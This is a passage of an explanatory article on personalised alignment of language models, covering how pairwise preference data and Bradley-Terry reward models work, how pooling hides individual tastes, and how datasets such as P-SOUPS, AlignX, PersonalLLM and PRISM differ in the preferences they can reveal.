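# Personal preferences in language models: what they consist of, how they differ between datasets, and how they are learned from few signals

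## What does it mean to prefer one model answer to another?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and most prompts have many acceptable replies. Developers narrow the range by collecting people's judgments of sample answers and training the model towards the kind of answer people favour. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In its standard form, RLHF treats everyone who supplies a judgment as though they had the same preferences, but people differ in how long they want an answer to be, and one reader may find an answer about religion or politics fair while another finds it slanted. Personalised alignment means adapting a model's behaviour to the preferences of an individual user rather than the average user. To do that, a developer first has to work out what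 the individual's preferences are, usually from little evidence.

Most of the evidence consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A collection of these records is called a preference dataset. The *RLHF Book*, an open textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives an example in which a user is panicking about a presentation due the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, then recommends one practice run and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a reader's choice between the replies mostly reflects which tone the reader prefers.

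The standard reason for having people compare answers, rather than write good ones for the model to imitate, is that judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject. Comparisons also work when there is no correct answer that a program could check, as there is for a sum. For example, people can judge which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

### How a preference dataset comes about

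Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in My Human Feedback?*, describe the origin of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers A and B, given the prompt) × Pr(choice, given the prompt and both answers)

Someone writes a prompt, one or more language models generate candidate answers, and a person chooses. Each step limits what anyone can learn afterwards.

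The prompts affect which tastes can influence people's choices. If people ask mainly for working code, they will mostly choose the code that works, and their preferences about tone will hardly affect the choice. For roughly this reason, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from the datasets they studied.

The candidate answers set a stricter limit on what comparisons can reveal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that generates the candidates almost never produces the religious reply, users don't get the chance to choose it, and collecting more comparisons won't reveal that some people prefer it.

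Some of the interfaces that Lambert collects let people declare a tie. Another has an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so even an indifferent person must lean one way. Whatever the interface, developers usually reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a recorded choice may not express a settled taste, since people sometimes construct a preference on the spot.

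For personalisation, it is also important that the record identifies the person who chose. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets contain several people's labels for the same pair and record who gave each label. The HelpSteer2 dataset provides aggregated scores without annotator identities. PRISM identifies its participants but assigns each conversation to only one of them, so no two people judge the same item.

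### From choices to scores

To train a model on comparisons, developers need to turn them into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

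The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The curve flattens towards the ends, so widening an already large gap changes the probability only slightly.

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between answers to score how much people will like an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that they often build one by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a part that outputs a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the model gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chose that answer, the penalty (the negative logarithm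 of the probability) is about 0.31. If they chose the other, the penalty is about 1.31, and the training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. After many thousands of such steps, the developer trains the language model itself to produce answers that score well, with a second penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length, warmth and number of bullet points. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the reward model then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If both answers in every pair are equally warm, the difference in warmth is always zero, so the weight on warmth can't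 be estimated from the data, however large it is.

This is why we separate a few terms that are easy to confuse. A preference dimension is one respect in which answers differ and people may have a taste, such as length. A latent preference is a taste that nobody observes directly, such as the weight a particular user puts on length. An analyst has to infer it from what the user chooses, says or does. Movva and colleagues add two terms that describe datasets, not people. A dimension is a measurable preference if the paired answers differ on it. In their example, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values if the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional. A measurable dimension is also an expressed preference if it predicts which answer people chose, as it would if people regularly chose secular answers over traditional ones.

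Expressed preferences are correlations. People may choose warm answers because those answers also tend to be long, so Movva and colleagues hold the difference in word count constant in their regressions. Even then, they do not claim that a feature caused anyone's choice.

### Two users who cancel out

Personalised alignment adds the user to the reward, which becomes r(x, y, u), the reward of answer y to prompt x for user u. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, state the goal as finding, for every user, the model behaviour that earns the highest expected reward from that user. In practice, a single model can serve everyone if it receives some information about the user it is answering.

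Without the extra letter, a model can miss preferences that individual users have. Suppose Ana and Ben compare many pairs of answers that differ only in length, by one unit. Ana's weight on length is +0.4 and Ben's is −0.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana chooses the longer answer with probability σ(0.4), about 60%, and Ben with probability σ(−0.4), about 40%. If we pool their choices in equal numbers and discard the names, the longer answer wins 50% of the time and the best-fitting weight on length is exactly zero, so length appears not to matter to anyone. In the terms above, length is measurable in this dataset, and each user's own choices express a preference about it, but the pooled choices express none.

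An unequal mixture does not help Ben. With four users like Ana for each one like him, the longer answer wins about 56% of comparisons, the fitted weight is about +0.24, and everyone gets longer answers. Pooled training has this effect because it combines everyone's comparisons without telling the model who made each choice.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analyst can recover the split between individuals from the anonymous 50%. An even split is equally compatible with a population in which everyone wavers, a population divided into two firm camps, and a population with no preference that the interface has forced to choose. Asking the same person again separates lasting disagreement from wavering. Two choices drawn at random from Ana's and Ben's pooled choices will conflict 50% of the time, while two choices by the same person on the same pair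 will conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The difference in taste between Ana and Ben accounts for only that gap of two percentage points, which shows how hard it is to tell taste from noise.

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators preferred different answers on about 39% of the pairs, not counting cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Unanimity is therefore a poor assumption, but the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain if the same people were asked again.

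Pooling can also have stranger effects than cancelling out people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equally common types of reader, with the following rewards for three summaries of a text.

| Reader type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

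The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it narrowly beats the long one in a vote. Type A picks the long summary 95% of the time, while types B and C each pick the medium one 73% of the time, which gives the medium summary 50.3% of the vote. By symmetry, it beats the short summary by the same margin. Standard training on these anonymous choices therefore ranks the medium summary first, even though no type strongly favours it. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in reward grows. Type A's preference between the medium and long summaries is three times as strong as B's or C's, but its votes reflect only part of that difference.

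Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) find in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained without information about who made each choice ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. Borda count is a respectable voting rule, so developers who pool their annotators' choices are in effect holding a vote, though few would describe it that way. Shirali and colleagues add that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone.

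### The case for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses results like these to argue for personalisation. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, pooled training produces a direct model, which doesn't suit the 40%. A user in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that suits them poorly on all three. The harm can be more serious than annoyance. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the model to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

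Gârbacea's claim that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, in which users with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses, holds only if the system reads each user correctly. A system that mistakes Ana's preferences for Ben's will keep giving her the shorter answer, which she would choose only 40% of the time. Picking between the two answers at random would give her the one she prefers 50% of the time.

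Other objections apply even to a system that infers its users' preferences perfectly. If everyone's model behaves differently, outsiders will find it harder to audit any of them, and a detailed profile of what a person likes can also be used to manipulate that person. In reply, Gârbacea proposes letting tone, length and format vary freely, requiring safeguards on value-laden topics, and keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise accommodates personal preferences only within limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

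The reply seems sufficient for length but less so for beliefs, as one of Guan and colleagues' own examples suggests. When the question is what happens after death, their non-religious user prefers to be told that brain activity ceases, and their Christian user prefers to be told that death is a transition to eternal life. Guan and colleagues present these as different expressions of the same universal values. But the two answers differ in what they assert as well as in manner, and it is not obvious that a rule against varying accuracy between users permits both.

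### A person, a group and a memory

Adapting to a person is different from adapting to a group, because members of a group differ among themselves. A model that answers in the way most Brazilians or most conservatives prefer may suit a particular Brazilian or conservative poorly. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found a wide spread of preferred values within every country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that averages can hide errors about groups too. If members of two equal-sized groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the population average of 50% but is wrong about both groups. They also point out that predicting one user well does not show that a model represents a population, or that a model matching a population suits any particular user.

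Groups are still useful because most users provide too few comparisons for a system to learn their preferences separately. Xie and colleagues note that systems can make up some of the shortfall by borrowing data from people with similar tastes. The group's preferences then serve as a first guess about the person's.

Remembering facts about a user is also different from learning their preferences. An assistant that has stored a user's peanut allergy and home city can suggest better restaurants without knowing whether the user wants a paragraph or a list. Xie and colleagues therefore treat user memory as a separate technique that complements learning from preference feedback. The distinction is less clear when the stored item is itself a preference, such as a note that the user dislikes bullet points, and Guan and colleagues use the term "preference memory" for a store that includes such items.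 Such a note usually records a stated preference, which the user has expressed outright. Ana may never have put a latent preference like her +0.4 into words, and may not know she has it.

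## Which preferences are built into the datasets?

Ana's taste for length can only show up in a preference dataset if she was offered answers of different lengths. Real people's choices are expensive to collect, so researchers in personalised alignment have mostly built their own datasets, most of which use a simulated user (a language model or a formula) to choose in place of a person. The builders also decide which tastes such a dataset contains, either by having a model write answers that differ in a particular respect or by giving the simulated user a rule about which respect matters. We call a dimension prescribed if the builders put it in by either method, and naturally occurring if it is one of the ways ordinary answers to people's prompts happen to differ.

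### Tastes written down in advance

P-SOUPS, which shares its name with a training method, is the simplest case. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents six preferences, written as instructions, in three opposed pairs. For expertise, a user wants an answer that either an elementary school pupil could easily understand or only a PhD student in the field could. For informativeness, the user wants an answer that is either concise or missing no background. For style, the user wants an answer that is either friendly and witty or unfriendly. Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight possible users.

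Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts and had a language model write two answers to each under an instruction stating a preference. GPT-4 received the same instruction and picked the better answer. Because both answers followed the same instruction, the team added a neutral answer and a negative one for contrast. The reward model then trained on four comparisons per prompt, of which GPT-4 decided only one. The other three (positive over neutral, positive over negative, neutral over negative) follow from how the answers were generated. A reward model can therefore do well by recognising which instruction produced an answer, which is easier than working out what somebody likes. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they define the preferences beforehand and that real people may not fit them. They later added sassy and sarcastic styles, which raised the number of users to 16.

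Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, kept existing answers unchanged and defined the users who choose between them. The answers come from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. In the two-user version of their dataset, UltraFeedback-P, one user always picks the more helpful answer and the other always picks the more honest one. A four-user version has one user for each of the four qualities.

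They then removed the pairs on which the two users agreed or were indecisive, which left about 4,000. Every remaining pair has one vote each way, so the votes cancel out, as with Ana and Ben, and an ordinary reward model got only 49.8% of the choices right. The four-user version is less extreme because the team removed only the pairs on which all four users agreed, along with each user's own ties.

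The same team's Pets dataset has a single prompt, which asks the model to talk about one kind of pet. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences each about birds, cats, dogs and rabbits. Two groups of users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six pairings. Their preferences are about the subject, not how the model writes. Pets is useful mainly for checking that a method works at all, since a method that can't distinguish the groups from a few choices between dogs and cats must be faulty.

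### From school grades to personas

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated about 1.4 million choices in three datasets for *FSPO*. In Reviews, the answers are reviews of well-known films, series, anime and books, and users prefer either positive or negative reviews and either concise or verbose ones. ELIX, short for "Explain Like I'm X", varies the educational level of an explanation. Its easy version has five users, from an elementary school pupil to an expert, and questions such as how beaches form. The harder version has 550 users whose knowledge varies by field, so a doctoral student in computer science and an undergraduate in biology may need different explanations of the same thing.

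Roleplay comes closer to ordinary use. A model generated its 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, region and gender. The prompts are mostly everyday requests for advice or recommendations. Some could come from anyone, while others relate to a persona's trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. The dataset excludes preferences about values by design.

At first the answers were too similar to reveal much. One small model's ten answers to the same prompt had a mean similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical, even at a high randomness setting. Asking the model to answer for a randomly selected persona lowered the figure to 0.81. For Roleplay, a model first listed several viewpoints on the question and then wrote an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos, another a recipe book and a third a cooking class.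 When several models wrote the answers, similarity fell to 0.71.

The personas also left many choices open. If a description doesn't mention food, the model judging on that user's behalf may choose vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. The team went through the pairs, and wherever the description was insufficient, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description to justify it. One finished persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who is interested in van life, worries about fast food and enjoys dark humour.

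Before this repair, repeated judgments of the same pair had an average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of 0.64 nats. A chooser who picks the same option two times in three has about that entropy, and a coin flip has 0.69 nats. After the repair, the average was 0.13 nats, which corresponds to picking the same option about 97 times in 100.

Many of a Roleplay user's tastes were therefore assigned at random. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because random tastes are less likely to reflect a language model's stereotypes of a 53-year-old woman. But tastes that go together in real people may not go together in this dataset, so a method that learns to guess one taste from another may learn the wrong associations. The team also regenerated data when users disagreed with each other too much, so the amount of disagreement is partly a design choice.

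### Ninety dimensions and no choosers

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignX, the broadest of the prescribed datasets, which has 1.3 million examples and 90 dimensions. The dimensions come from psychology (the Big Five personality traits, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Murray's system of needs), research on recommender systems and AI alignment, and interest tags on sites such as Facebook and Zhihu. A user can be positive, negative or neutral on each dimension.

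About 93% of the examples come from Reddit, where many people reply to the same post, so real people wrote most of the replies, but no real person chose between them. A language model rated how strongly each reply showed each dimension, and a clustering program grouped replies with similar ratings. The team then drew two replies from different groups and labelled one as preferred. In their example, a parent asks for advice about a daughter with learning difficulties. One reply is warm and the other curt, and the user, whose profile lists "low agreeableness", prefers the curt one.

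To give that user a history, the team searched the collection for 16 comments on other posts with similar ratings, and for 16 other pairs whose winners and losers had similar ratings. These can come from different people, so an AlignX user is a composite of people who seem alike on some of the 90 dimensions. The team also had a language model describe the user by comparing the winning and losing replies in the same pair that a personalised model later has to predict. This probably explains much of why their best models picked the winner 91% of the time from such descriptions, but only about 60% of the time from comments or past choices. Li and colleagues call AlignX primarily a testbed, because little of it comes from conversations between people and language models.

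In one experiment they reversed users' preferences to see whether a model would follow, but they left out UltraFeedback-P because it rests on what they call universal values. That seems right, as hardly anyone wants the less honest of two answers. People may well differ over how much helpfulness they would give up for honesty, but a user who looks at only one score never has to make that trade.

### Users mixed from reward models

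A persona prompt asks a model to choose as a particular sort of person would, such as someone of a given age and profession. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) thought this produced simulated users who were too much alike, so they built the users in *PersonalLLM* without persona descriptions. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They wanted answers of similar quality, without obvious differences in helpfulness or length, so that the remaining differences would be matters of taste.

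Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user i is a list of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

Rᵢ(x, y) = w₁RM₁(x, y) + w₂RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

Suppose there were only two reward models. The first scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and the second scores A at 1 and B at 2. A user who gives the first model a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2 scores A at 2.6 and B at 1.2, and picks A. A user with the weights swapped scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.8, and picks B. Each new set of weights defines a new user, so the number of possible users is unlimited.

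The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares of a whole, with a parameter α that controls how even the shares are. When α is large, every user is close to an equal blend of the ten reward models, so they all want nearly the same thing, and when α is very small, each user is practically one of the ten. In much of their analysis the team used α = 0.05, which is small enough that a thousand users are mostly variations on ten types. The expected sum of the squared weights, (α + 1) / (10α + 1), is then 0.70, where 1 would mean that a single reward model had all the weight and 0.1 that all ten shared it equally.

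For comparison, Zollo and colleagues prompted one reward model with 1,000 personas from a public collection. A majority of the personas chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, while a majority of the mixed users did so on only about half. At least five of the eight answers were someone's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts with the mixed users and 30% with the personas. Zollo and colleagues also object that choosing for someone based on their race, gender or age is reductive and arguably discriminatory.

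The comparison is good evidence against that way of prompting personas, but it uses only one reward model, and the personas had not been through repairs like those made for Roleplay. Greater variety also does not by itself make the preferences more realistic. The differences between reward models presumably come from their training data and design, and nothing ties a particular mixture of them to a kind of person. The team does not claim that its users behave like people. They compare their dataset to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that helped computer vision advance even though telling apart 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task.

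### PRISM: real people, on difficult subjects

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023. The sample includes groups matched to the census in the UK and the US, and 33 smaller studies cover other countries. It still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants first filled in a survey that asked them to write, in their own words, how an AI language model should behave, which the team compares to writing a constitution. They also described their own values and used sliders to rate how much various qualities mattered to them. Most people agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54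 and a standard deviation of 26. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for liking particular answers. The team suggests that features of the conversations, the models or the task may be responsible, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people misjudge their own tastes.

Each participant then held about six conversations. Two were on anything they liked, two on something important to them or their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of the 21 models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants wouldn't anchor on the numbers. The best-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at every later turn. Because these came from the same model, they were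 more alike than the opening replies, and their scores were closer together.

The dataset contains 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. A set of four rated answers gives six pairs and a set of two gives one, so each person contributes at most about 45 pairs, most of them from opening turns. Ratings also record how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, which a simple choice does not. But they are noisier, and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

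PRISM's dimensions are the natural differences between the answers of 21 models, since no one prescribed how the answers should differ. PRISM still influenced which tastes could matter through the prompts it encouraged. Participants discussed abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict more often when they had chosen the controversial category, while unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. The subject changed which models people liked. Zephyr-7B, an open model, ranked highly on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

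Singh and colleagues object that many PRISM prompts are unlike what people ask an assistant, and cite one asserting that the moon landing was faked. Only a third of the conversations were unguided by design, so the objection is fair if the aim is to recommend podcasts. For studying political or cultural tastes, the guided conversations make PRISM valuable. They also make it hard to see why Li and colleagues excluded PRISM from their reversal experiment for the same reason as UltraFeedback-P, that it is a dataset about universal values.

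### The 50-word limit

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't distort people's judgments of everything else and participants would have less to read. These are good reasons, but the limit makes PRISM a poor dataset for studying preferences about length. Suppose one person would like 150 words on a subject and another would like 600. Shown answers of 30 and 50 words, both will probably choose the longer one, and the data won't show that their preferences differ.

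Choices between answers of similar length also give little information about a user's preference for length. In the Bradley-Terry model, when a user's weight on length is small, the information a choice gives about that weight is proportional to d², where d is the difference in words between the two answers. If the typical difference shrinks from 200 words to 20, estimating the weight equally well takes about a hundred times as many choices, and PRISM has only about 45 pairs per person.

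Even under the 50-word limit, longer answers scored higher. People may have wanted more than 50 words, or the extra words may have added something useful. This doesn't show that people would prefer 600 words to 300. The models were told to keep to the limit but weren't cut off at it, so longer answers may have come from models that were worse at following instructions and differed in other ways too. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The limit probably affects content as well as length, since 50 words on abortion leave little room for both a position and its qualifications.

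### Control and realism

The table compares the datasets. The last column is approximate, and in several rows it is the number of examples divided by the number of users.

| Dataset | Who chooses | How the answers were made | What varies | Choices per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 under an instruction; the rest follow from how the answers were made | A model wrote them to instructions | Expertise, informativeness, style | Drawn from 10,000 prompts |
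| UltraFeedback-P | A rule that reads one quality score | Taken from an existing dataset | Helpfulness, honesty; in one version also instruction following and truthfulness | 4,000 or 7,500 |
| Pets | A fixed ranking of animals | GPT-4 wrote sentences about each animal | Cats or dogs | No fixed number; methods see 1–4 as examples |
| Reviews | A language model with a user description | Models wrote them for different personas | Sentiment, conciseness | Tens of thousands |
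| ELIX | A language model with a user description | Models wrote them for different personas | Educational level | 52,000 (easy) or 970 (hard) |
| Roleplay | A language model with a persona | Several models wrote them from different viewpoints | Many everyday tastes | 280 |
| AlignX | Nobody; the makers declare a winner | Mostly Reddit users wrote them | 90 psychological and behavioural dimensions | 16 past choices, 16 comments or a description |
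| PersonalLLM | A weighted mix of ten reward models | Eight leading models answered freely | Whatever the reward models disagree about | Scores for 8 answers to each of 10,402 prompts |
| PRISM | 1,500 real people | 21 models answered in about 50 words | Whatever differs between the models | 46 ratings |

Simulated users are useful because the researcher knows their true preferences. If a formula gives Ana a weight of +0.4 on length, researchers can check whether a method recovers +0.4. Nobody knows a PRISM participant's true weight, so researchers can only test whether a method predicts choices it hasn't seen. Simulated users can also judge the same pair any number of times, and two of them can judge identical answers, unlike PRISM's participants. They are also cheaper. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that simulated feedback costs a fiftieth of what crowdworkers do.

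Datasets with simulated users leave out much of the difficulty of learning real people's preferences. P-SOUPS has eight kinds of user, so three well-chosen comparisons, one for each dimension, are enough to identify a user who always chooses consistently. Real people are more varied, and they tend to be less consistent than simulated users, whose makers filter out inconsistent choices. Singh and colleagues, for example, built their three datasets by showing the judging model each pair in both orders and discarding the pairs on which its choice changed.

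People and models can also judge differently when both are told which preferences to apply. Jang and colleagues compared six methods on the P-SOUPS preferences, using first GPT-4 and then 24 crowdworkers as judges. GPT-4 ranked the team's Personalized Soups method first, while the crowdworkers ranked it second.

The most direct test of imitation is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment, using their profiles. Overall, the simulations ranked the four models being tested in roughly the same order as the participants did. But they matched individual participants' judgments far less well than participants matched their own, raised different topics, and were much more alike than the participants were. A simulation can therefore predict which model a group will prefer and still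 be a poor guide to what any one person in it wants.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the answers in Community Alignment differ in values, then had real people choose between them. With PRISM, an analyst has to find out how the answers differ before working out which preferences the choices could reveal.

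## Do the same preferences appear in every dataset?

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding how a dataset's answers differ, without deciding beforehand which differences to look for. They applied it to seven preference datasets and compared the results.

Besides PRISM and Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues concentrated on Arena, HH-RLHF and a Reddit dataset. Arena consists of votes from a public website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. HH-RLHF consists of annotators' judgments. One part counts the more helpful answer as preferred, and the other part counts the less harmful one. In the Reddit dataset, people rather than language models wrote both answers, as comments on the same post. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The remaining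 two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the mixture of preference data used to train a model called Tulu 3.

### From two answers to a few features

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's gives a third list, which represents how the two answers differ, but nobody can read it. To extract differences that people can name, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them:

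e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction that the network learns once for the whole dataset, and each z is a number showing how far a particular pair differs in that direction. "Sparse" means that most of the z's are zero, and here only about 4 of the 32 are nonzero in a typical pair. With so few numbers, the network does best by learning differences that recur in many pairs, such as one answer using a list and the other not. A positive z means that A has more of the feature, and a negative z means that B does. The calculation hasn't used anyone's choices yet, so the features describe only what the dataset can measure.

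Movva and colleagues next described each feature in words. They showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values of the feature and asked what distinguished the answers. They did this five times, had a smaller model apply each candidate description to 300 new pairs, and kept the description whose results correlated best with z. They then dropped any feature whose correlation was not statistically significant, leaving an average of about 20 of the 32 features per dataset. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so a description such as "uses informal or slang language" is a rough label. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a description.

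The last step brings in the choices, through a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how well the feature predicts choices between answers of the same length. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has more of the feature than when B does. A change of −31% for refusing means that, if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

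### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict choices, and compared the predictions with those of a reward model, which can use anything in the text. They scored both by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model rates A's chances higher in a pair where the person chose A than in one where the person chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

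Averaged over the five main datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Guessing scores 0.5, so the features recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, even though only about four were active in each pair. This share varied widely between datasets. It was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

HH-RLHF is probably harder because the features describe only the answers, not the prompts. Whether a refusal is good depends on whether the prompt asks for help with violence or for a recipe, and HH-RLHF has plenty of both kinds. When Movva and colleagues gave a predictor based on the full embeddings some information about how prompt and answer interact, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, compared with an average gain of less than 0.01 across datasets.

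The features also match the reasons people give fairly well. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

### Where the datasets disagree

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers annotators saw varied in different ways. In PRISM, answers to a question about abortion or religion differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, nearly all the answers engage, and they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options or bring up social justice. This is probably because PRISM's answers came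 from 21 separate models, while a single model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote all of Community Alignment's.

The choices differ too. The table gives some of the largest effects, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19%) | Refusing (−31%); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21%) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31%); a long explanation or personal anecdote (+29%) | A brief reply without substance (−12%) |
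| HH-RLHF | A neutral tone without profanity (+14%) | Deflecting or expressing uncertainty (−14%); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14%) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44%); a neutral, formal tone (+9%) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14%) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36%) | Prose instead of lists (−48%); emphasis on sustainability (−34%) |

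Two preferences recur across the datasets, one for direct and relevant answers and one for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most others are specific to one dataset. PRISM's participants, for instance, wanted the model to engage with contentious subjects but stay balanced. Asserting a definite opinion lowered the win rate by 8%.

Each dataset has its own 32 features, so these lists can't be compared directly. Movva and colleagues therefore took 12 general descriptions and had a language model apply all of them to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Some effects changed direction between datasets. Giving a flippant joke in place of serious advice makes an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of informality. Reddit's voters like a critical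 stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment's annotators don't.

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one model had declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other had complied, and users almost always voted for the model that complied. In PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, fulfilling a harmful request lowers a response's win rate by 34%.

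### Why sustainability lost

The examples in Community Alignment suggest that annotators disliked answers that raised sustainability when it was irrelevant to the request. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another person, a beginner who wanted help building a website, was told to consider the environmental impact of their online presence. General hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

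These answers lost because they changed the subject. The model that wrote them was instructed to express diverse values, and it evidently did so even when the prompt gave it no reason to. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to penalize mentions of sustainability rather than changes of subject, and then give a low score to a good answer for someone who asks how to cut their household emissions.

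The measured preference for a feature can therefore depend on what else tends to appear with it in the dataset. If Community Alignment had contained many questions about insulation and electric cars, the same annotators' choices might have shown a positive effect for sustainability.

### A common list of preferences

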